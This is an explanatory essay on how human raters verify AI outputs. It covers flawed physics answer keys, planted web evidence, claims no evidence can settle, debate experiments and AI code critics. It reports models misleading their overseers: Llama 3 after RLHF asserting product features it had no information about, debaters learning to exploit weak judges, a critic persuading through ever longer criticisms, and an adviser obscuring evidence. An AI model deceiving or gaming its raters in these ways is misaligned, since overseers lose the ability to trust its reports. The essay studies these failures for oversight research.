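Checking a claim against evidence can still give the wrong verdict if the evidence is wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the answers. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

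A rater using the original answer key would have marked correct work as wrong, and training on those ratings would have rewarded the specialists' mistakes. The specialists found their errors only because the model's answers differed from theirs. When a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the rater marks the wrong answer as right and nobody has a reason to check it again.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited.

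One remedy is to check both the reference and a strong model's answer whenever they disagree. Another is to have a second specialist solve each problem independently, which could also reveal mistakes that the model and the first specialist share. But Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so finding a second specialist for each would be hard. Ambiguous questions need a different remedy. When two of their problems turned out not to specify every convention, they changed the grading to accept the conventions that models had used.

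Missing evidence is hard to interpret. If a search finds nothing about a village doctor who supposedly invented a surgical tool in 1890, the claim may be false, or the records may never have gone online. A rater who rejects every claim without a source will penalize true but obscure facts, while one who accepts such claims will reward fabricated ones. The rater could mark the claim as unconfirmed, but not if the task only lets them choose between two answers.

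A rater's search may also turn up pages published to promote the claim being checked. For example, a company that sells a supplement might place articles about its benefits on several websites. A model that searches the web may repeat the claim, and a rater who looks it up may find the same articles. The rater then seems to have several confirmations, but they all come from the company. The best evidence that this could mislead raters is indirect. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching raised belief in false news articles.

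Raters can trace a claim to its origin and count independent sources instead of pages. This takes longer than reading the search results, and raters may not be able to tell from the pages who paid for them.

### Claims that no available evidence settles

A rater can't check today whether a company's sales will rise next year. Even the outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. A rater needs many such forecasts to see whether rain falls on about 70% of those days, and a developer who wants to train on the results has to wait for them. The simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues used are available sooner, but they require someone who can simulate the future well.

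No later outcome can show whether a judgment of quality was right. Chandra and colleagues observed that models lack physicists' "taste" in research problems and tend to propose ones that dwell on uninteresting details. They could not quantify this, and they note that physicists don't fully agree about what makes a problem interesting. A project can collect several expert opinions and record how much they differ. This measures what experts prefer, and there may be nothing else to measure.

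A log can verify only some of the claims a model makes about its own work. If a coding agent says that it ran the tests and they passed, a log of its commands can confirm or refute this. If it says that it chose a method because it was the safest, the log shows which method it used but not why.

A model can also state something as fact without having any information about it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Llama 3 was sometimes not told whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted. It still told the shopper that the product had it in 20.9% of these cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. A rater could tell that the claim was unsupported only by seeing the product information the model had been given.

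The researchers also tried to measure what the model "believed" by recording the probability it gave to each answer on multiple-choice questions. After RLHF, its statements to shoppers were less consistent with these probabilities. But the probabilities also come from the model, so they are not independent evidence of why it made those statements.

### Debate with verified quotations

A rater can miss an omission because nobody points it out. In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each side gains by pointing out what the other left out.

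In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could read and quote the text, and a program marked every quotation that matched it word for word. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

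The program rules out invented quotations but not selective ones. In the bridge repair example, one debater could accurately quote the approved budget, and the judge would still need the other debater to quote the final cost.

The gain of 28 percentage points for human judges is relative to having no evidence, so it doesn't show that debate helps raters who can open the source themselves.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experiments, including this one, in which judges were less accurate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, the wrong one half the time, than with a debate. In one of the experiments, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

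Debate seems to help less when the debaters have no source that the judge lacks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

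The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. It finished nine points ahead of the adviser group, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of about 90 and 80 people.

For AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a small, cheap model therefore can't assume that debate will help.

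Training debaters against a weaker AI judge can also teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which this happened, although the training also raised accuracy on mathematics problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but all four did worse as the AI grew stronger.

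### AI critics of code

A critic model reads an answer and points out possible faults, which the rater can then check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used RLHF to train critics for code. On code with naturally occurring LLM errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

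The 63% measures preference, so it could partly reflect how the comments read. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", which is stronger evidence that they detect errors people miss. Most of that data was not code, although the researchers had trained the critics on code.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A person with a critic therefore seems better at this job than either alone.

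Critics are most useful when a rater has too many claims to check. If a critic flags six of the 40 claims in the earlier example, including both false ones, the rater can find the errors with six checks. But the rater may assume that the other 34 claims are true, much as Jain and colleagues' raters relied too heavily on an AI's verdict. A critic can also point out an omission if it has the missing fact, but it can't determine whether a forecast will come true.

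A critic may also learn to persuade rather than inform, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it won by writing ever longer criticisms.

### What each tool catches

The table shows what the three basic tools can do about each kind of error and, in brackets, how strong the evidence is. "Strong" means that several studies or simple arithmetic support the entry, "moderate" that the evidence is limited or comes from a related task, and "weak" that the evidence is small or indirect. "By definition" means that the entry follows from what the tool does.

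| Error | Code execution | Search | Source access |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements that mislead | Can't test the impression a text gives (by definition) | Can find omitted facts if the rater looks for them (weak) | Lets the rater compare the whole answer with the source, but people still miss some slant (weak) |
| More claims than time allows | Runs many tests quickly but misses faults on untested inputs (strong) | Catches only false claims that the rater looks up (strong) | Catches only errors about the parts that the rater reads (moderate) |
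| Wrong, missing or planted evidence | Can reveal a wrong reference answer if someone recalculates it, but a test with a wrong expected result misleads (moderate) | Can expose bad evidence or return more of it (moderate) | Shows whether the source makes the claim, not whether the claim is true (by definition) |
| No evidence that settles the claim | Shows whether a program works, not whether experts will approve of it (strong) | Finds background but not the outcome of a forecast (by definition) | A log shows what a model did, not why (by definition) |
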